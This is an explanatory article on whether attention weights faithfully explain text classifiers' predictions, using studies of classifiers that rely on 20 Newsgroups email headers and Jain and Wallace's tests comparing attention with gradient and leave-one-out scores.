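# Attention weights as explanations in text classifiers, and whether they reveal reliance on email headers and other non-semantic features

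## How a text classifier uses attention, and what it would mean for attention to explain a prediction

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or one of ten topics. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and are hard to understand from their internal numbers. Many of them compute an attention weight for each word, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much that word's position contributes to a single summary of the text. Developers can highlight the words with high weights, and they often present the highlighted text as the reason for the prediction.

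Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a classifier's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that it mostly does not, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) still treats the question as open. The question matters when a classifier has learned something it should not have, such as recognising an email's topic from its header. Someone who checks the words highlighted by attention for such faults needs the header to be among them.

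### From words to a prediction

Most of the evidence concerns one design, a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a typical version in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. The network first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector of 200 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) then processes the embeddings once from left to right and once from right to left, keeping a running memory. At each word position it produces a hidden state made up of 200 numbers from each pass. The hidden state at position i, written hᵢ, depends on the word at that position but can also carry information from any other word in the text.

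The attention layer gives each hidden state a score:

bᵢ = q · tanh(W hᵢ)

W is a table of learned numbers that turns the 400 entries of the hidden state into 200 (the full formula also adds a constant). The function tanh squeezes each of the 200 into the range from −1 to 1. The query vector q is another learned list of 200 numbers, the same for every text. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so a hidden state scores high when its transformed version resembles q. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) used the same scoring formula in an early classifier of this type, described in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. They likened the query vector to a fixed question, "what is the informative word", and called the resulting number an "importance weight", which implies that it measures importance.

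A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

aᵢ = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(b₁) + exp(b₂) + … + exp(bₙ))

In a three-word review, "the film dragged", the words might have scores of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.09 for "the", 0.24 for "film" and 0.67 for "dragged". The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. No weight is ever exactly zero, and because the weights sum to 1, raising one must lower at least one other. In longer texts most weights are tiny. The film reviews in one of Jain and Wallace's datasets average 179 words, and equal weights in a review of that length would each be less than 0.006.

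The network then takes the weighted sum of the hidden states:

h = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

In the example, h is 0.09h₁ + 0.24h₂ + 0.67h₃. For each label, a final linear layer multiplies the entries of h by that label's learned numbers and adds the products. The classifier predicts the label with the highest total.

Training adjusts the BiLSTM, W, q and the final layer together to reduce the network's errors, without labels showing which words should get weight. Attention is used because it improves accuracy, though the gain can be modest. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that learned weights beat equal weights by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The design is still in use. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the same sequence of BiLSTM, scores, softmax and weighted sum.

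### From weights to a heatmap

To make a heatmap, a program colours the background of each word, using stronger colour for larger weights. Yang and colleagues' network has weights for sentences as well as words. They multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight so that important words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. In their restaurant reviews, the highlighted words included "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". They also found that the weight on "good" tended to be low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, as one would hope from a network that takes account of phrases like "not good".

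Jain and Wallace show a heatmap of a hostile film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", for which the network's output was 0.01, almost as negative as possible. The heatmap highlights "waste", and they admit that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible. The arithmetic partly supports this, since a position with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the sum h. But the weight multiplies a hidden state, which can also carry information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine that the vector at "movie" comes 80 per cent from "movie" and 20 per cent from "the" and "good". A strong colour on "movie" would then mislead anyone who took it to be about that word alone. The weight is also never negative, so the colour cannot show whether a position pushed the prediction up or down.

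Recent applied work mostly does not address these complications. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) lists interpretability among the advantages of attention and points to the weights on "stunning" and "crashes". *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* describes a patient to whom a model assigned an 86 per cent risk of dying within 29 months. The paper attributes the score mainly to the patient's other illnesses and treatments because the sentences mentioning them had higher attention weights (0.081 and 0.069).

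*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) claims that strange attention patterns, such as heavy weight on place names or neutral words, can reveal biases in the training data. Its heatmap covers a single comment, and the weight falls on the insulting words, as a person would expect, so the example cannot show whether attention would reveal a bias.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

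Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often conflate the two.

An explanation's plausibility to users can differ from its faithfulness to the model. In an example from Wiegreffe and Pinter, an AI system predicts rain and gives as its reason that the god of thunder is angry. Users would much prefer an explanation about atmospheric pressure. But if the system does base its forecasts on the god's anger, its explanation is faithful, and its designer needs to know about it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing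 explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore reveals little about its faithfulness. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes an experiment in which human judges decided whether the three most heavily weighted words in a text were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed strongly with one another (a Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their agreement is evidence of plausibility, but they had no way to judge faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model would not need the explanation.

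Showing that users make better decisions with the heatmap than without it also doesn't establish that the heatmap reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking heatmaps would accompany the correct answers, but the colours would have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers can instead treat a heatmap as a claim that some words mattered more than others, and test that claim on the model, for example by erasing the coloured words. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, because an explanation is always a simplification, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. For attention, the inputs of most practical interest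 are those where the classifier relies on the wrong features.

### Non-semantic features and shortcuts

A non-semantic feature is a part of the text that predicts the label in a particular dataset but is irrelevant to the question the classifier is meant to answer. Email headers are the standard example because Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) found a classifier that used header words such as "Posting" and "Host" to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The choice between "a" and "the" would be another example if one of them happened to appear more often in a dataset's favourable reviews.

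A shortcut is a feature that works on the training data because of an accidental pattern there, and fails on data without that pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from image recognition. One network recognised cows by the grass they stood on and missed a cow on a beach. Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others. A word in an email header is also a shortcut if a classifier relies on it in this way. Some shortcuts do have meaning. For example, a classifier might treat an actor's name as praise because that actor's films in the dataset happened to be good.

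Ordinary accuracy figures do not expose shortcuts. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so a feature that happens to predict the label in the first predicts it equally well in the second. Developers who suspect a particular feature can run the model on the same text with and without it and compare the results. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can foresee every such feature, so developers look at heatmaps in the hope of finding ones they did not suspect.

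Using heatmaps to find out whether a classifier relies on email headers also tests whether the heatmaps are faithful or merely plausible. When a heatmap highlights "waste" in a negative review, it matches what the reader expects, and it would look just as convincing if the network had relied on something else. But if a classifier relies on the header, a faithful heatmap will highlight "Posting" and "Host", which looks absurd, while a merely plausible one will highlight "God" and "belief", and nobody will notice that the classifier relies on the header.

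### Three questions to keep apart

A heatmap can expose an email header only if the model uses the header, attention falls on it, and a person would notice that attention. Each condition needs its own evidence.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers remove or alter it and see whether the prediction changes, or they try the model on texts from another source that lack the feature. Removal can mislead when a model needs only one of two clues, a case Zhou and colleagues consider. Deleting either clue leaves the prediction unchanged, so whichever is deleted first looks useless. In natural datasets, it is also hard to tell whether an accurate model relies on the accidental clue, on real evidence, or on both. Zhou and colleagues therefore plant the clue themselves. They assign labels to texts at random, which makes the original wording uninformative, and then alter certain words to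 match the new labels. Any model that does much better than chance on new texts altered in the same way must be using the planted words.

It is easier to measure where attention falls than to establish whether the model uses those words. Researchers add up the weights on the words in question to get their attention share, then compare it with those words' share of the text. A header that fills a tenth of an email would receive a tenth of the attention if all the weights were equal. Attention share alone does not show whether the model uses the words. The final layer may make little use of a heavily weighted hidden state, and a header with hardly any weight may still affect the prediction through the hidden states of other words. To connect attention with use, researchers have replaced a model's attention weights or deleted the most heavily weighted words, then measured how much the prediction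 changed.

A user study by Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that explanations can help people notice when a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After seeing which parts of the images had driven the predictions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The explanations came from LIME, which alters the input and records how the output changes, so the study doesn't establish whether attention weights would expose the same kind of fault.

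Heatmaps may be harder to interpret on text than on images. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with randomly chosen colour strengths and asked them to rate how important a given word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings should have depended only on the colour, but the 7,500 ratings also varied with factors such as word length and sentence length, and short words tended to get lower ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colouring of adjacent words also shifts the ratings. Many readers might therefore underestimate the importance of short words such as "a", "the" and the "Re" in an email's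 subject line, even if a heatmap colours them correctly.

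## Email headers in the 20 Newsgroups data: evidence that classifiers rely on them

The misleading headers that Ribeiro and colleagues found come from the popular 20 Newsgroups dataset. It contains around 18,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups on subjects such as atheism, medicine, ice hockey and computer graphics, according to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a free machine learning library. The classifier has to predict which group a message came from.

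The messages look like emails. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a tool that shows what classifiers have learned, includes one from the medical group. It opens with the sender's name and address, the subject ("help for kidney stones"), the sender's organisation, the number of lines, and a field called "NNTP-Posting-Host", which names the computer that sent it. The text about kidney stones follows and ends with the sender's first name.

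### A classifier that looked accurate

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) to separate messages in the Christianity group from those in the atheism group. The SVM could learn a curved boundary between the two classes, and its only input was the words in each message, without their order. It classified 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly.

The researchers examined individual predictions and found that the SVM relied on the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A classifier that used only this word could therefore label more than a fifth of the training messages almost perfectly. The held-out messages had the same kinds of header, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

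### How LIME found the header words

An SVM with a curved boundary has no simple list of word weights to inspect. LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats the classifier as a black box and experiments on one message at a time:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of, say, "atheism".
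3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original message, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Copies that keep most of the message therefore count for more.
4. It fits a linear model to the results. This model has a starting value and adds a fixed number for each selected word that is present. LIME limits it to a few words, such as six or ten, so that a person can read it.

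LIME fits the linear model g by minimising the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, where f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the copy's weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They are positive for words that push the prediction towards the class and negative for words that push it away.

*LIME*, an introduction to the method, gives an example with a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both header words, so removing them should reduce the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Deleting them brought the forest's actual output close to 0.31, which moved the message to the other class.

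In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a forest of 500 trees reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on the same two groups, but it classified the message chosen as an illustration correctly for the wrong reasons. Anyone can check the forest's dependence on the words LIME identified in that message, without trusting LIME, by deleting them and running the classifier again. The example also shows that the problem was not limited to SVMs.

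Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the words a classifier uses when those words are already known. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews and allowed each to use at most ten words in any review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one after another, did much worse on decision trees because changing one word at a time often didn't affect the prediction.

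In another test, they added ten artificial features to the reviews. Each feature appeared in 10 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other in the training and validation data, but was equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 per cent of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 per cent. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. This user picked the better forest more reliably with LIME than with the simpler deletion method. However, the simulation assumes that a user recognises a bad feature on seeing it.

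LIME can select different words each time it explains the same prediction, because it deletes words from the message at random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on one message from the Christianity and atheism data, recording six words per run, and found that the selection varied. A word's absence from one LIME explanation is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. Many of the words LIME chose most often were also uninformative about religion, though this may be because the classifier really relied on them.

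### Testing the classifier on web pages

Deleting words shows that particular predictions depend on the header. To estimate how well the SVM would do without such clues, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, using human-curated lists and the web directory DMOZ. They also trained a second SVM on newsgroup data from which they had manually removed many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere.

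| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| SVM trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the web pages, so the original SVM had learned little that was useful there. A developer comparing the two classifiers on newsgroup messages would have chosen the original, which was 5.4 percentage points better on those messages but 11.7 points worse on the web pages.

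The difference can't all be attributed to headers, because the cleaning also targeted other clues, including the names of frequent posters. The SVM trained on the cleaned data still lost almost 20 points when it was tested on web pages, either because web pages are written differently from newsgroup messages or because some shortcuts remained after the cleaning.

### Whether people could use the explanations

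Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning.

In the first study, workers compared the two SVMs and chose the one they expected to perform better in the real world. They saw six messages, with up to six important words for each classifier beside each message. The researchers ran four versions, with 100 workers in each. They found the important words with either LIME or the simpler deletion method, and chose the messages either at random or so that the explanations together covered as many important words as possible. Workers were good at identifying the cleaned SVM in every version, and did best with LIME and messages chosen for coverage.

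In the second study, workers tried to repair the original SVM. Ten workers each looked at ten messages, with ten important words per message, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the SVM without the words each worker had marked, producing ten new classifiers. They showed each of these to five more workers, producing 50 classifiers, and after a third round they had 250. The workers' deletions improved accuracy on the web pages, even though the workers knew nothing about those pages.

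A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. When the researchers chose messages for coverage, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the messages were chosen at random, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. The workers also largely agreed. At least half of them had selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them had selected 68.

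These results suggest that highlighted words can help people find shortcuts. People with no training in machine learning could see that "Posting" was a bad reason for classifying a message as atheist. But they could only delete words that the explanations included, and they judged those words by their meaning, so a shortcut that looked relevant might have survived.

### Signatures, quotations and names

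Headers are only part of the problem with this dataset. scikit-learn trained a naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often each word occurs in each group, on messages about atheism, religion in general, computer graphics and space. Its most informative words for atheism included "atheists" and "god", but also "keith", "livesey", "caltech" and "edu". The documentation identifies several kinds of clue:

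- Header fields such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" and "Distribution" are more common in some groups than in others.
- A header or signature can reveal that the sender works or studies at a university.
- The word "article" indicates how often people quote earlier messages, because the line that introduces a quotation usually begins "In article".
- Names and email addresses identify people who were posting to a group at the time.

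The classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.882 on the original messages. (F1 combines the share of messages assigned to a group that belong there with the share of the group's messages that the classifier finds. Macro F1 averages this over the groups, and 1 is perfect.) When the developers stripped headers, signatures and quotations from the test messages only, the score fell to 0.773. When they also stripped the training messages and retrained the classifier, the score was 0.770.

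The similarity of the last two scores suggests that the original classifier had learned plenty of topical words as well as the header clues. Naive Bayes counts each word separately, so a strong clue in the header does not stop it from learning about "god" or "space". An SVM or a neural network fits all its weights together, so a strong clue can reduce how much it learns from the others. The fall from 0.882 also probably overstates the reliance on non-semantic features, because stripping the header removes the subject line, which in the kidney stone message describes the topic precisely, and the removed quotations often discuss the topic too.

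ELI5 provides more direct evidence from logistic regression, which gives every word a weight for each group and adds the weights up. The weights can be read straight from the model, so no separate explanation method is needed. In a classifier for atheism, Christianity, medicine and graphics, the largest weight for medicine was on "pitt" (2.016), ahead of "doctor" (1.951). For Christianity it was on "rutgers" (1.193), ahead of "church" (1.030). Both words look like parts of university addresses. The words "posting", "nntp" and "host" all counted against Christianity, in line with what Ribeiro and colleagues had found. The top words for graphics were all topical, such as "images", "files" and "3d", so the same classifier can depend heavily on a shortcut for one label and much less for another.

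Removing headers and signatures from both the training and test messages reduced this classifier's accuracy from 89.1 to 85.2 per cent. Giving less weight to words that occur in many messages, one of several other ways of preparing the text in the tutorial, brought accuracy back to 89.2 per cent, still without headers. So the original classifier was using header clues even though the rest of the text contained enough evidence to do equally well.

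Even after the first round of cleaning, the classifier gave high weights to "do" and "my" in the kidney stone message. The tutorial suggests that such words may be more common in some groups than in others, which would make them non-semantic features, much like "a" and "the".

According to scikit-learn's *fetch_20newsgroups*, the documentation for the function that downloads the data, the function removes headers, signatures and quotations only if the user asks. The header filter follows an exact standard, but the other two are sometimes wrong. Names can remain even when the filters work, because people mention one another in the body of a message. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their SVM picked up the names of prolific posters when they removed the headers.

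Names are harder to spot than header fields. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate messages about electronics from messages about cryptography. For one message, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". They considered all three words relevant, which made the classifier seem credible. But Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so those words may have been clues to who was writing. A reader who doesn't know the newsgroup could easily take them for technical terms.

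Many researchers avoid these difficulties by stripping the data first. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze removed all headers, footers and quotations before comparing explanation methods on the dataset. That makes sense for studying topic classification, but it also makes it impossible to see which methods would have revealed a classifier's reliance on headers.

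### What is known about attention on these messages

None of the classifiers described so far computes attention weights. The SVM, the random forests, naive Bayes and logistic regression all work from an unordered collection of words, and LIME isn't a form of attention. The newsgroup studies show that ordinary training can produce classifiers that rely on headers, but they did not test whether attention weights would be high on those headers.

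Zhou and colleagues cite classifiers' reliance on email headers in the 20 Newsgroups data as their reason for expecting attention to highlight non-semantic features, but their own experiment did not use newsgroup messages.

The original attention dispute included newsgroup data. Jain and Wallace trained networks to distinguish messages about hockey from those about baseball, using 1,426 messages for training and 334 for testing. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same version of the data and the same split, and they tell users of their released code to repeat Jain and Wallace's preparation steps. Both studies therefore treated the headers the same way, but neither paper mentions whether they were removed.

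Two details suggest that the headers had been removed from the messages Jain and Wallace used. The one message they print begins with a remark about baserunning and has no sender, subject line or host. The messages also average only 115 words and punctuation marks, whereas in scikit-learn's four groups, the average full message, including headers, contained 159 different words. The comparison is rough because the groups are different and Jain and Wallace may have left out long messages. Still, it would be surprising for complete hockey and baseball messages to be so much shorter.

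The hockey and baseball results do not show whether attention weights would have highlighted the headers. Either the headers had been removed from the data, or they were still there and neither paper reports how much attention they received.

No published study appears to report a classifier's own attention weights on newsgroup messages with headers. The closest example is in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks* (2017), which trains a separate network to produce a mask marking the words most important to a trained classifier. One message about Apple hardware contained "rutgers", "camden" and "edu", which probably came from a header or signature. None of them was among the mask's 15 highest-ranked words, which were mostly topical, such as "mac", "drive" and "disk".

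That could mean that the classifier did not use the address, or that it did and the mask failed to show it. The example includes no deletion test to tell which. The mask is also of doubtful reliability for this message, since only five of its top 15 words appear in the list of words the message contained.

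## Jain and Wallace's tests: comparing attention with other importance scores and swapping the weights

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on trained networks and found that neither held consistently when the encoder was a BiLSTM.

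Besides the hockey and baseball messages, they used six other datasets in which a classifier chooses between two labels:

- film reviews from the website IMDb
- single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST)
- tweets that may or may not report a drug's side effects
- news articles about either business or world affairs (AG News)
- hospital discharge summaries that may or may not carry the billing code for diabetes
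- discharge summaries of patients with either acute or chronic anaemia

They also included question answering and natural language inference, in which the network predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Jain and Wallace put the same kind of attention layer on top of different encoders. The most important comparison is between the BiLSTM and an averaging encoder, which passes each word's embedding through a simple layer on its own, so its hidden states contain no information from other words. The averaging encoder classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM, so differences between the two are not simply due to one being a worse classifier. A convolutional encoder, which combines each word with a few of its neighbours, falls somewhere between them.

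### Two other ways to score a word

A gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in its input. The network receives each word as a long list of numbers, with a 1 in the place reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else. If y is the output (say, the probability that a review is positive) and xₜ is the 1 for the word at position t, the word's gradient importance is

gₜ = |∂y/∂xₜ|

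If this score is 0.3, lowering the 1 to 0.99 would change the output by about 0.003. The vertical bars discard the sign because attention weights are never negative. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients because they wanted to know how much each word mattered given the attention shown in the heatmap. The score therefore leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights.

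Leave-one-out importance is simpler. The researchers delete one word, run the whole network again and measure how far the output has moved. The network recalculates its attention weights each time, so this score does include a word's effect on the weights. To measure the movement they used the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between the old and new probabilities of each label:

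TVD(p, q) = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Suppose a network gives "the film dragged" a 20 per cent chance of being positive and an 80 per cent chance of being negative. If deleting "dragged" changes these to 30 and 70 per cent, the leave-one-out importance of "dragged" is the distance between the two predictions, ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

Each measure ranks the words in a text, and so does attention. To compare two rankings, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every possible pair of words:

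τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. In the earlier example, attention ranked "dragged" first, "film" second and "the" last. If the gradients rank "film" first, "dragged" second and "the" last, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings near 0.

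### How closely attention agreed with the other scores

The table gives the average τ between attention and the other scores for the seven classification datasets. Each cell has two figures, one for each label.

| Dataset | Average length in words | BiLSTM, gradients | Averaging encoder, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
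| Drug tweets | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Baseball, hockey | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes (no, yes) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

On IMDb, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. For the averaging encoder, they agree on more than four fifths of pairs. The BiLSTM's attention weights therefore carry some information about which words matter, but ranking words by those weights would often put them in a different order from the gradients.

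The hockey and baseball messages have the lowest BiLSTM gradient correlations of any dataset in the study, at 0.08 and 0.13. Attention and gradients agreed on only 54 and 57 per cent of pairs, even though the classifier was very accurate (F1 0.94). The correlation was statistically significant in 31 per cent of the baseball messages and 48 per cent of the hockey messages, compared with nearly all the IMDb reviews. Jain and Wallace don't explain why the correlations are so much lower for this dataset. The messages alone can't be the reason, because the averaging encoder reached a correlation of about 0.65 on the same ones.

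The correlations were statistically significant for every discharge summary, mostly because the summaries are so long. Even a weak correlation across 2,000 words is very unlikely to arise by chance, so significance is not a good guide to the strength of the relationship here.

### Whether irrelevant words explain the low correlations

A 179-word review contains 15,931 pairs of words, and most of them consist of two words that hardly matter, such as "of" and "then". Any method ranks such words in a nearly arbitrary order. Two methods could therefore agree completely about the three words that determine a prediction and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this shortcoming of the measure.

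Jain and Wallace give two reasons for doubting that irrelevant words account for their results. First, if these words were the whole problem, they should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. But on average, those two measures correlated better with each other than either did with the BiLSTM's attention, by more than 0.2 in one comparison and about 0.25 in the other. Natural language inference was an exception. Second, the averaging encoder processed the same texts, with the same irrelevant words, yet its attention weights correlated much better with both measures. For leave-one-out scores, the average difference in correlation between the two encoders was about 0.375.

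The averaging encoder shows that a high τ is possible on these texts, but its advantage over the BiLSTM comes partly from how the gradient is calculated. When each hidden state depends on only one word and the attention weights are held fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by another number, so the two are bound to be related. In a BiLSTM, a word can also affect the output through the hidden states of other words.

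Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words. They did not test this because it would require choosing how many words to compare and correlating lists that contain different words. They do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the correct measure of importance, and they admit that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective.

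Later researchers questioned whether agreement is a sensible test at all. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the comparison with five newer methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. They used the same BiLSTM design and also DistilBERT, a small transformer (a type of network that uses attention in every layer instead of once at the end). For the BiLSTM, the newer methods had an average τ of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. For DistilBERT, the figures were 0.11 and 0.17, so the newer methods agreed with attention slightly more than they agreed among themselves. (These averages leave out pairs of methods that share an algorithm.)

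If low agreement disqualified attention in DistilBERT, it would disqualify nearly every other method too. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the test assumes one of the methods is close to ideal.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, also showed that τ can be a poor measure of the similarity a reader sees. For one film-review sentence, the heatmaps looked much alike, and almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ between them was 0.01. They recommended that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Their earlier paper had allowed one exception, for cases where the correct ranking is known.

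A weaker version of the BiLSTM result holds despite this criticism. On IMDb, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a τ of 0.65 with each other but only 0.20 and 0.22 with attention. Attention is therefore a poor substitute for the other methods, though this does not prove that those methods were right.

More recent studies compare attention directly with the effect of removing words. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, labelled film reviews and news articles with classifiers built on BERT, the larger transformer from which DistilBERT derives. They hid each method's top-ranked words and recorded how much the prediction changed. Scores based on attention alone did notably worse than scores based on gradients or on altering the input. But one method that multiplied attention weights by gradients did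 about as well as SHAP, a widely used method that hides different combinations of words.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) measured how removing parts of a prompt changed the probability of the answer a language model had written. A transformer performs many separate attention calculations, known as heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. This average predicted the effects of removal well for some models and badly for others. The researchers then used 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each, to learn how much to rely on each head. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that need many removals for every new text. Attention weights can therefore contain good evidence about importance even when the raw average is misleading, but the researchers needed removal experiments to find out which weights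 to trust.

### Shuffling the weights

For the swapping test, Jain and Wallace changed a trained network's attention weights directly and left everything else alone. The simplest version uses random shuffles:

1. Run the network on a text and keep its hidden states, attention weights and output.
2. Shuffle the weights so that each one lands on a random position. The hidden states stay as they were.
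3. Calculate the weighted sum again with the shuffled weights, and pass it to the final layer.
4. Measure the total variation distance between the new output and the original.
5. Repeat this 100 times and take the median distance.

In many texts where one word had most of the weight, shuffling the weights barely changed the output. A heatmap would present that word as the reason for the prediction, and in a long text a shuffle will almost always move the large weight to another word, so one would expect a large change. For the hostile film review in which attention highlighted "waste", the median change was 0.006, on an output that can range from 0 to 1.

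This can happen because applying the final layer to the weighted sum gives the same result as scoring each hidden state separately and averaging the scores with the attention weights. Suppose the three hidden states in "the film dragged" score −4, −4.5 and −5, where negative numbers favour a negative review. The original weights (0.09, 0.24 and 0.67) give an average of −4.79, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns into a probability of 0.008. Putting all the weight on "the" gives 0.018, and putting it all on "dragged" gives 0.007. No set of weights could change the output by as much as 0.01, because every hidden state already has a strongly negative score.

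BiLSTM hidden states tend to resemble one another. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the hidden states in a text align with their average, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average score for each dataset was between 0.43 and 0.77, far above the values for random vectors.

The sigmoid can also hide substantial changes in the score, because it is almost flat where the probability is near 0 or 1. The network was already almost certain that the "waste" review was negative, so a set of weights that made it even more certain would barely change the probability.

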